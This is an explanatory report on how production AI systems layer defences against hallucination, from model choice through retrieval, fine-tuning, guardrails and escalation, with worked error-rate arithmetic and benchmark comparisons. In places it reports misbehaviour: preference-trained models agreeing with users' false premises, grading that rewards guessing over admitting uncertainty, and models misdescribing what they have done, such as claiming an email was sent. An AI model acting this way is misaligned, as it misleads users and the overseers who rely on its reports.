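# How production AI systems combine several layers against hallucination: base model, retrieval, fine-tuning, preference alignment, structural constraints and output checks

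## What hallucination is and where a system can prevent it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and the same skill lets it answer customers' questions, summarise medical guidelines or draft legal research. It also produces hallucinations, which are fluent statements presented as fact that are false or not supported by the model's sources.

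*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) traces the first formal use of "hallucination" to research on automatic summaries, where models added content that the original document did not contain. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements as well. Both senses are still in use, and they describe different failures.

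A false statement can come from the model's memory, meaning the patterns it learned in training. In *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications*, Hiriyanna and Zhao (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the minimum investment in a product called the Quantum Fund. GPT-4 had no document about that product and replied with incorrect history about George Soros's fund of the same name.

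A model can also add claims that aren't in the document it is working from. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about a fixed set of documents. In one response, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, but the document it cited didn't contain that claim. Of the 40 responses in the test, 12 had a hallucination of some kind.

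*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines factuality as agreement with the world and faithfulness as agreement with the input. A model can improve more on one than on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 19 percentage points ahead of its predecessor at avoiding falsehoods on open questions, and 29 points ahead when the model had to stick to a given text.

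### Grounded and true

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. It is grounded if the documents or records supplied to the model support it, but a grounded claim can still be false. Suppose a shop has cut its refund period from 60 days to 30, with store credit until day 90, but the old page is still in its help centre. A customer asks, "Can I get a refund after 30 days?", the system finds the old page, and the model answers that refunds run for 60 days. A checker that compares the answer with the page will pass it, so the fix is to delete the page.

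*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded a real case of this sort. The study ran 18 combinations of model and surrounding software on 230 financial requests. An AI auditor checked each claim against the material the system had retrieved and against outside evidence, and it agreed with human experts on about 92% of sampled claims. One system reported that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. The claim was grounded in reading notes the system had retrieved on Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, but it was wrong, since the book itself gives about 2.5%.

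True claims also often lack support in what a system retrieved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in only 0.9% of its responses in that test, but 14.78% of its claims were true and unsupported by what it had retrieved. Zhou and colleagues counted a claim as a hallucination only if it was both unsupported and refuted, because 43% to 91% of unsupported claims, depending on the system, were true. Other researchers also count unsupported claims that haven't been refuted, so published hallucination rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

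### One refund question, step by step

Each place where the shop can act against such errors is a layer. The first is the base model, the general-purpose model to which the shop adds everything else. Its training text probably included thousands of refund policies but perhaps not this shop's, so its likely error is a plausible guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) connects such guesses to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones. The choice of model strongly affects how often a system hallucinates. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared systems that answered questions on Luxembourg's civil code using the same keyword search. Hallucinations appeared in 8.3% of answers with GPT-5 and 45.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

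Next, the shop or its supplier trains the model further. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions paired with the desired answers, some of which decline to answer. Preference alignment uses judgments of which outputs are better. The aim is a model that sticks to the policy page and admits when the page does not settle the matter. But *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark study, warns that learning from human preferences can make a model agree with a user's mistaken premise to seem helpful. A customer who writes "since you refund for 60 days, where do I send the shoes?" may get an address without being corrected. Das and colleagues tested their GPT-5 system with keyword search on new questions that a legal expert wrote about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The system hallucinated in 15.6% of answers to general research questions and in 30.8% of answers to the 26 questions with a false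 premise.

When the customer's question arrives, software searches the shop's documents and places the most relevant ones in the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and combining it with writing an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. With RAG, the model uses this shop's own refund policy instead of guessing from refund policies in general. Retrieval typically fails by fetching an outdated page, fetching the warranty page instead, or finding nothing.

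The model then drafts the answer. Even with the correct page, it may misread a condition or add free return postage that no page mentions. In one response that Zhou and colleagues audited, the system had retrieved a report that a toy company's shares were down 18% for the year, but it told the user they were up 16.6%. The layers that address this step are the earlier fine-tuning and alignment, which were meant to teach the model to follow its evidence.

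After that, or during drafting, the software enforces a format through structural constraints, which are rules that make some outputs impossible. The shop might require the outcome to be "refund", "store credit" or "neither", and the policy number to be one that exists in its database. This prevents the system from citing an invented policy, but it can still choose the wrong outcome from the permitted ones.

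Before the customer sees anything, a guardrail checks the draft and can pass, correct or block it. Its detector compares each claim with the fetched page. Detectors let some errors through and stop some sound answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five wrong. Weighting the sample to represent all 14,274 accepted claims gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were slips at a boundary rather than outright inventions. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The shop's equivalent would be giving a customer who asks about the refund period an answer that is off by a few days.

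Finally, the guardrail can send the case to a person, but it may escalate the wrong ones. The system that Hiriyanna and Zhao built escalates when the similarity between the retrieved text and the question falls below a minimum score, which is 0.75 for general questions, 0.80 for financial ones and 0.85 for compliance. Similarity is a poor guide to whether a text contains the answer. A question about a fund that does not exist scored 0.772 and went to a human only because the system had classed it as financial. As a general question, it would have passed.

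These layers take effect at different times. Model choice, fine-tuning and preference alignment determine the model itself, so they affect every later answer. Retrieval, structural constraints, guardrails and escalation act on each request. When the refund period changes, the shop can replace a document the same afternoon, but a policy trained into the model stays there until someone retrains it. The layers that act on requests add work, and usually delay, to every answer. Surveys group the layers differently. Cossio puts retrieval with the model-level measures, while Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, put it under data.

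### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Two rates measure how many hallucinations get past the layers. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The customer cares mostly about the answer-level rate, which can be high even when the claim-level rate looks negligible.

Call the claim-level rate *p*. A single claim is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. If errors strike claims independently, all *n* claims in an answer are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one hallucination is

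1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a 2% error rate per claim, the probability that a 20-claim answer has no errors is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about 33% of such answers contain at least one error. Among five-claim answers, about 10% do. To bring the share of 20-claim answers with errors down to 5%, the shop would need a per-claim error rate of roughly 0.26%, about an eighth of the starting rate.

Real errors are not independent. The table shows the formula's result for the average answer length of four systems next to the measured rate.

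| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate if independent | Answer-level rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search, GDPR (Das and colleagues) | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with keyword search, civil code (Das and colleagues) | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Pi software (Zhou and colleagues) | 126.8 | 0.62% | 55% | 41.7% |
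| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the WorkBuddy software (Zhou and colleagues) | 41.6 | 0.92% | 32% | 27.4% |

The formula overestimates every time. Part of the gap arises because answers vary in length, which an average doesn't capture. The rest suggests that hallucinations cluster in some answers rather than spreading evenly. One outdated page can cause errors in every sentence that draws on it. A model can also commit to a wrong answer and then produce further falsehoods to justify it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) demonstrated this by showing GPT-4 its own false justifications one at a time, and the model identified 87% of them as wrong.

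The two DeepSeek rows show that claim-level and answer-level rates can rank the same set-ups differently. The model did better per claim in Pi than in WorkBuddy but worse per answer, because its answers in Pi were three times as long. A company that judged the two set-ups by claim-level rate alone would pick the one that misinforms more of its customers. It could also lower its answer-level rate just by shortening the model's answers, but shorter answers may not be what customers need.

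### The case for several layers

A theoretical argument against relying on a single remedy comes from Cossio, who relays a proof that for any computable language model, there is some set of questions and correct answers on which it will make mistakes, however long it is trained. Cossio concludes that safeguards outside the model are indispensable. The proof supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it constructs the correct answers to contradict the model and doesn't establish how often a model will fail on refund questions.

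The better argument for combining layers is practical. As Hiriyanna and Zhao point out, rewording the instructions cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Retrieval can supply it, but does not guarantee that the model will use it properly. Fine-tuning teaches behaviour, but is poorly suited to facts that change. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, reports that retrieval becomes less reliable in fast-moving fields and that fine-tuned models struggle outside the fields their training covered. Hiriyanna and Zhao borrow their answer from computer security, where nobody relies on a firewall alone to protect a network. They propose using several different defences in sequence, so that one catches what another misses.

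One proposal combines three layers (carefully designed prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning) with escalation to a person. In an accompanying test on 100 questions, a working system was 89% accurate, compared with 59% for plain GPT-4. The system produced no hallucinations, while GPT-4 produced three, and it escalated 12 questions.

This test measured the whole system, and the evidence is rather thin. With no hallucinations in 100 questions, the true rate could still be around 3%. Grading was automatic, with no review by financial experts. The new system had eight documents to draw on and GPT-4 had none. The gain was by far the largest on financial questions, where those documents held the answers (from 33% to 100%, compared with 78% to 85% on general knowledge). Much of the improvement may therefore come from retrieval alone, but Hiriyanna and Zhao never switched the layers on and off one at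 a time, so the test can't show whether it did. The procedure they list includes no fine-tuned model and no check of the finished draft.

The surveys recommend combining techniques but do not measure how well the combinations work. Cossio recommends a hybrid of outside tools, retrieval, fine-tuning and guardrails, with stricter settings for medicine, law and finance. Li and colleagues observe that earlier surveys did not evaluate how the remedies interact, and they focus on combining retrieval with step-by-step reasoning. Lamba and colleagues call for coordinated measures across data, training and use, and tabulate published results for each technique. Those results come from separate studies that used different tests and different measures, such as exact-match scores, calibration error and the share of comparisons won. They therefore cannot be added together or used to work out how much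 a second layer helps once the first is in place.

Which single remedy works best also varies by task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied models that recommend add-on "skills" for AI agents and often invent the names. Retrieval cut the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Having the model review its own output instead mostly replaced invented names with no recommendation, and a high share of the few remaining names were still invented. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of made-up software packages, self-review helped more consistently than retrieval, but both helped only modestly. A company has to test its layers together, on its own questions, because a layer that worked elsewhere may not work there or may add little to the layers already in place.

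## The base model: what it knows and when it guesses

Suppliers build a general-purpose model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word, and post-training then includes fine-tuning and preference alignment. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucinations to both stages. Pretraining produces a model that can't tell some falsehoods from truths, and the tests on which suppliers compete then reward it for guessing. The paper calls the result of pretraining alone the "base model". This report calls that the "pretrained model" and keeps "base model" for the finished product that a company starts from.

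### How error-free text leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

It is tempting to blame mistakes in the training text, but the paper's proof assumes that the text has none. The proof links writing to an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Picture a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. A pretrained model can take this test as it is, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |E| be the number of plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. A model that does badly has either put high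 probability on particular falsehoods, which it will then write, or put too little on the truths, which leaves more for falsehoods. The result is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their actual share of the training text. Both corrections are usually small. With birthdays, for example, the first is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. So a model will write false statements where it can't tell them from true ones.

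A model's errors depend on whether the answer follows a pattern and whether the model can apply it. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell. Counting letters also follows a rule, but not every model can apply it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps before answering, spells the word out and finds one. A better model fixes that error but can't fix a wrong birthday, because nothing about a person's name hints at the date.

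For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper extends a bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about birthdays that appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who finds that a fifth of all sightings are of species seen only once should expect about a fifth of future sightings to be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once indicates how often the model will encounter facts missing from its training text. In those cases, it gives a date about as often as the training text would, and the date is almost always wrong.

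The full bound subtracts several terms. With *s* for the share of facts seen once, *m* for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and *N* for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, with *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million. With ten thousand, there is no guaranteed minimum. The rule of thumb therefore applies only to very large collections of facts.

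### Objections to the theory

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, objects that Kalai and Vempala's original framework counts as fact whatever belongs to the distribution that the training documents come from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it correctly stated a small shop's refund period that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated a mistake from a Wikipedia article. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text, which contains errors, to make more of them, which seems right for popular misconceptions.

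The proof's assumption that facts are arbitrary, with every possible answer equally likely, also fits some business questions poorly. Refund periods, for example, cluster around a few common values, so a model that has never seen a shop's policy will often be right if it answers "30 days". This lowers the model's error rate, but the answer is still wrong for a shop that allows 14 days.

The bound's most important limit is that it covers calibrated pretrained models, not the products that companies buy. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answers only from a fixed table and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never states a falsehood.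 It is a poor model of language, but a company might still be glad to offer it to customers. The theory explains why suppliers start post-training with a model that makes things up, but it can't predict how much of this remains in the model they sell.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining hallucination on grading. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which suppliers compete, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale, but its instructions may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

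The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and charge for errors accordingly. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

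When *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 60% sure of its answer, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and 0 for declining, so it should decline. With no penalty for wrong answers, the expected score for answering rises to +0.6, and the model should guess even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

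A company can use the same arithmetic on its own test questions. If a wrong promise about a refund costs the shop nine times what a correct automatic answer saves, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 90%. The rule makes declining the better choice when confidence is below the threshold, but it doesn't make the model's confidence accurate. A model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% will keep answering and losing points. Teaching a model when to decline takes further training.

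The claim about grading has weaker support than the mathematics. It rests on an incentive and a survey of ten benchmarks, not on an experiment in which a supplier changed the scoring, retrained a model and measured the difference. Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers in mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, agrees that not penalizing wrong guesses encourages models to attempt every question, but it objects to this only in tests of factual knowledge. In coding, it argues, an attempt that might not work can still be useful. That distinction seems fair where software can run the attempt and reject it if it fails, because an invented refund rule can't be checked that way.

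Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories don't distinguish minor errors from dangerous ones, and they leave out hedged answers, omitted details and clarifying questions. In customer support, a clarifying question is often the best reply.

### Two numbers for comparing models

A company choosing a model should separate how much it knows from how often it guesses when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, measures both. The original test had 6,000 questions in six domains, including business, health, law and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical,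 which suggests that models had not simply memorised the published ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. That is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. What it calls the hallucination rate is

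incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

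The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the current version, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and it declines or is only partly right on the other 9. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, although it answers only about 12% of all questions wrongly. A model that got 40 questions right and 12 wrong would misinform users equally often, but its rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%.

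A model with a low hallucination rate can also have limited knowledge. Fable 5.2 takes the top three places for net score, with 67, 65 and 64 at its three highest effort settings. With its 4% hallucination rate, Argon would be among them if its accuracy were much above 65%, so it must know considerably less than Fable 5.2. The extreme cases are tiny models. In a ranking that Artificial Analysis published before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough for a phone, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. That means it rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how much it knows.

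Carbon's rate also varies with the effort setting, from 4% at medium effort to the 11% reported at high effort. A company that tests a model at one setting and deploys it at another may find that it guesses more or less often than it did in testing.

Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. The table applies the penalty rule to Fable 5.2's results and to a hypothetical cautious model with 60% accuracy and Argon's 4% rate.

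| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Fable 5.2 (79 right, 12 wrong) | Cautious model (60 right, 1.6 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −29 | 46 |

The cautious model scores higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. This comparison assumes that each model behaves the same whatever the penalty. A model that adjusts to a stated threshold would decline to answer more often as the penalty rose. A company can test whether a model does this by running its own questions with several thresholds in the instructions.

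In other tests, "hallucination rate" means a different fraction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives the August version of GPT-5 an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If both figures are shares of all questions, the model declined to answer only 5% of them, and Artificial Analysis's formula would give a hallucination rate of 91%.

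Recall has improved quickly. When the firm launched its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best accuracy before the October revision was 67%, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 79% on the harder set. A company that chose its model on this evidence a year ago has reason to compare models again.

### OpenAI's tests on conversations with known errors

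Short recall questions don't resemble most conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI also tests its recent models on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two measures on these conversations. The first is the share of responses with any factual error, which corresponds to the answer-level rate, and the second is how often the new model repeats the error the user flagged.

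GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat errors that users had flagged. The card reports similar improvements for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their predecessors. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the models reason least, which is encouraging for customer support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for updated versions of the two cheaper models, also includes a section on user-flagged cases.

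OpenAI warns against reading these results as error rates in ordinary use, because it chose conversations prone to hallucination. The selection may also make new models look more reliable than they are. An earlier model failed in every conversation, sometimes by chance, so an equally unreliable new model would avoid some of those errors while making others in conversations the collection doesn't include. This problem especially affects the measure of repeated errors. Counting any error is a better guide, though it still covers only topics on which older models made mistakes.

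Earlier announcements gave relative improvements instead. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. A 52.5% cut could take the share of hallucinated claims from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, and a company needs to know which. Readers also can't combine these reductions with the GPT-6 results, which are measured per response rather than per claim.

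A third OpenAI figure seems to measure how often a model misdescribes its own abilities, rather than its general error rate. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The post places this benchmark under alignment and describes a hallucination evaluation on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe what it could do. The two percentages differ by almost exactly that factor, so the 4.2% seems to concern statements such as "I have sent the email" or "I can open that file" and has little bearing on medical or legal facts.

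The number was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test set-up. Noise of that size is nearly as large as Astra's 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Astra did better than Sol in every version of the post, so the ranking is more believable than either percentage.

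### Facts that no base model has

All these tests ask about facts that a model could have learned, but much of what a company's customers ask about was never in the training text. The shop's internal rules for exceptions are private, and its new 30-day refund period may be more recent than the model. Other facts are specific to one case, such as the date a customer bought a pair of shoes, a patient's latest blood results or the exclusions in one household's insurance contract. In the theory's terms, such facts appear zero times in training, and even the best possible model can only say that it doesn't know them.

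Sometimes the question doesn't include the information the model needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobiles. The answer may be accurate about mobiles but still wrong for that user. "Can I still return these?" is also incomplete unless the system can see the order or the model asks what "these" are.

Documents and customer records can fill such gaps, but the model's tendency to guess remains a problem. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer, just as it does when there is no search. For a shop that supplies every fact itself, it therefore matters more that a model declines when the answer is missing than that it has broad knowledge. If the search finds no page on refunds for sale items, a model that has learned to guess can still tell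 the customer they have 30 days to request one.

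## Retrieval: giving the model documents to answer from

The simplest way to give a model the shop's documents is to paste all of them into its input with every question. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* suggests this for collections under 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 500 pages, which could be enough for many shops. A bank or a publisher of case law has far too many documents for this, so its software has to pick a few passages for each question. If it picks the wrong ones, the model can still write an equally fluent answer.

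### How the software finds a passage

The software first cuts each document into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens. A cut can separate a statement from the words that explain it. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk from a filing by a company called ACME: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The chunk doesn't name the company or the quarter, so a search for ACME's growth in a particular quarter may miss it. If the search does find it, the model may attribute the growth to another company. In the shop's policy, "Refunds run for 30 days" could land in one chunk and "Sale items are excluded" in the next.

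Overlapping the chunks helps. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used chunks of 600 tokens with an overlap of 120. Anthropic's remedy is to have a language model write a note of 50 to 100 tokens that places each chunk in its document, for instance by naming ACME and the quarter. The software attaches the note to the chunk before indexing it. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, this cost $1.02 per million tokens of documents, paid once. The note can be wrong, and a wrong company name would distort every later search that uses it.

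Next, the software builds an index. A keyword index scores chunks by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and limits the effect of repetition. In a chunk of average length, under common settings, it multiplies the weight of a word that occurs *f* times by

2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2)

That is 1 for a single occurrence, about 1.4 for two and just under 2 for ten, so a page gains little by repeating "refund". Keyword search is good at finding exact strings. Anthropic gives the example of the error code "TS-999", for which a search by meaning might return pages about error codes in general. But keyword search can miss a page on "returning footwear" when the customer asks about sending back trainers.

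An embedding index can find relevant text even when its wording differs from the question's. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software picks the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. A close match may still be irrelevant. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because its text uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name is William Luther. Many systems run both embedding and keyword searches and merge the results.

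The customer's own words may be a poor search query. "What about sale items?" makes sense only after a question about refunds, so a model can first rewrite it as a standalone question. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched with standalone questions for this reason when they built the Korean finance test dialogues in *K-FinHallu*. But a rewrite may drop a condition that the customer mentioned three messages earlier. Other questions need analysis before anyone can search well. Magesh and colleagues gave Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depends on negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

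The model receives only the top-ranked chunks, so if it gets 20, it won't see the right chunk if that chunk ranks 21st. In reranking, a second model reduces this risk by scoring a longer list (150 chunks in Anthropic's tests) and keeping the best 20. The table shows the share of relevant documents that each method failed to place in the top 20, averaged over code, fiction and scientific papers.

| Search method | Relevant documents missed |
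|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings, with a note on each chunk | 3.7% |
| Embeddings and BM25, with notes | 2.9% |
| Embeddings and BM25, with notes and reranking | 1.9% |

The full combination cuts failed retrievals by 67%. These figures measure only the search, not how many wrong answers the improvements prevent. The tests didn't include customer support or law. Reranking also adds some delay to every request.

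The software then combines the instructions, chunks and question into a prompt. Including more chunks makes it more likely that the prompt contains the answer, but also adds distracting text. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 chunks and got the best results with 20.

Finally, the model writes the answer, often with citations. Citations let a reader check a claim, but a real source may not support the claim attached to it. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the virtual world Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind Second Life.

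### Errors after a successful search and after a failed one

A company can split its error rate according to whether the search found the passage that answers the question:

error rate = P(found) × error rate when found + P(missed) × error rate when missed

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model is wrong 3% of the time when it has the passage and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 2.7% + 4% = 6.7%. Questions where the search fails are a tenth of the total but account for about 60% of the errors. The table shows what two improvements would achieve.

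| Change | Found | Error when found | Error when missed | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Better search | 95% | 3% | 40% | 4.85% |
| Fewer errors after failed searches | 90% | 3% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Both | 95% | 3% | 10% | 3.35% |

In this example, getting the model to decline more often when the passage is missing prevents more errors than halving the number of failed searches, but about 3 customers in 100 now get "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer. Once the model declines properly, better search removes only another 0.35 points of error, though it gives more customers an answer. Even a perfect search would leave the 3% of errors that the model makes when it has the right passage.

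The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's results. If the share of questions with a failed search fell by two-thirds, from 5.7% to 1.9%, and the model's error rates were again 3% and 40%, the overall error rate would fall by just over a quarter, from 5.1% to 3.7%.

Models make mistakes both when the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question and when it isn't. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted test questions by whether the supplied text was enough for a definite answer. They used a language model to do the sorting, and it was 93% accurate on 115 human-labelled cases. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. Smaller models often hallucinated or declined even when the text was sufficient.

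Leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time even when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, sometimes because a partial clue was enough. A company that blocks all such answers will lose some correct ones, which matters more for a general knowledge assistant than for a shop's assistant.

Joren and colleagues count a text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so a search that returns the shop's outdated refund page has succeeded by their definition.

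### Hallucinations in a Korean financial service

Cho and colleagues also report a field test of a financial chatbot deployed in Korea. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers for errors of any kind, including outdated source documents and mishandled prompt attacks. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinated answers, or 21.9% of the 2,265.

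This estimate assumes that the 526 flagged answers nobody inspected were hallucinated as often as the inspected ones, and that the unflagged answers contained no hallucinations. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the 526 were hallucinated and 33.1% if all of them were. Cho and colleagues also count 11 unnecessary refusals as hallucinations. Without those, the estimate drops to 20.8%.

In 65 of the other 213 confirmed cases, the chatbot answered even though the retrieved passages lacked the evidence. In the remaining 148, the passages had the evidence, but the chatbot contradicted it, added something unsupported or missed the point of the question. Invented details account for 73 cases. Better search could therefore have prevented at most about 30% of these hallucinations. A company that knows only its overall error rate can't tell whether most of its errors come from failed searches, as in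 the worked example, or from how the chatbot uses the passages it retrieves, as here.

### Commercial tools for legal research

The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised its retrieval-based tool as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at another legal publisher, Thomson Reuters, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, which they had registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't select the ones on which the tools failed.

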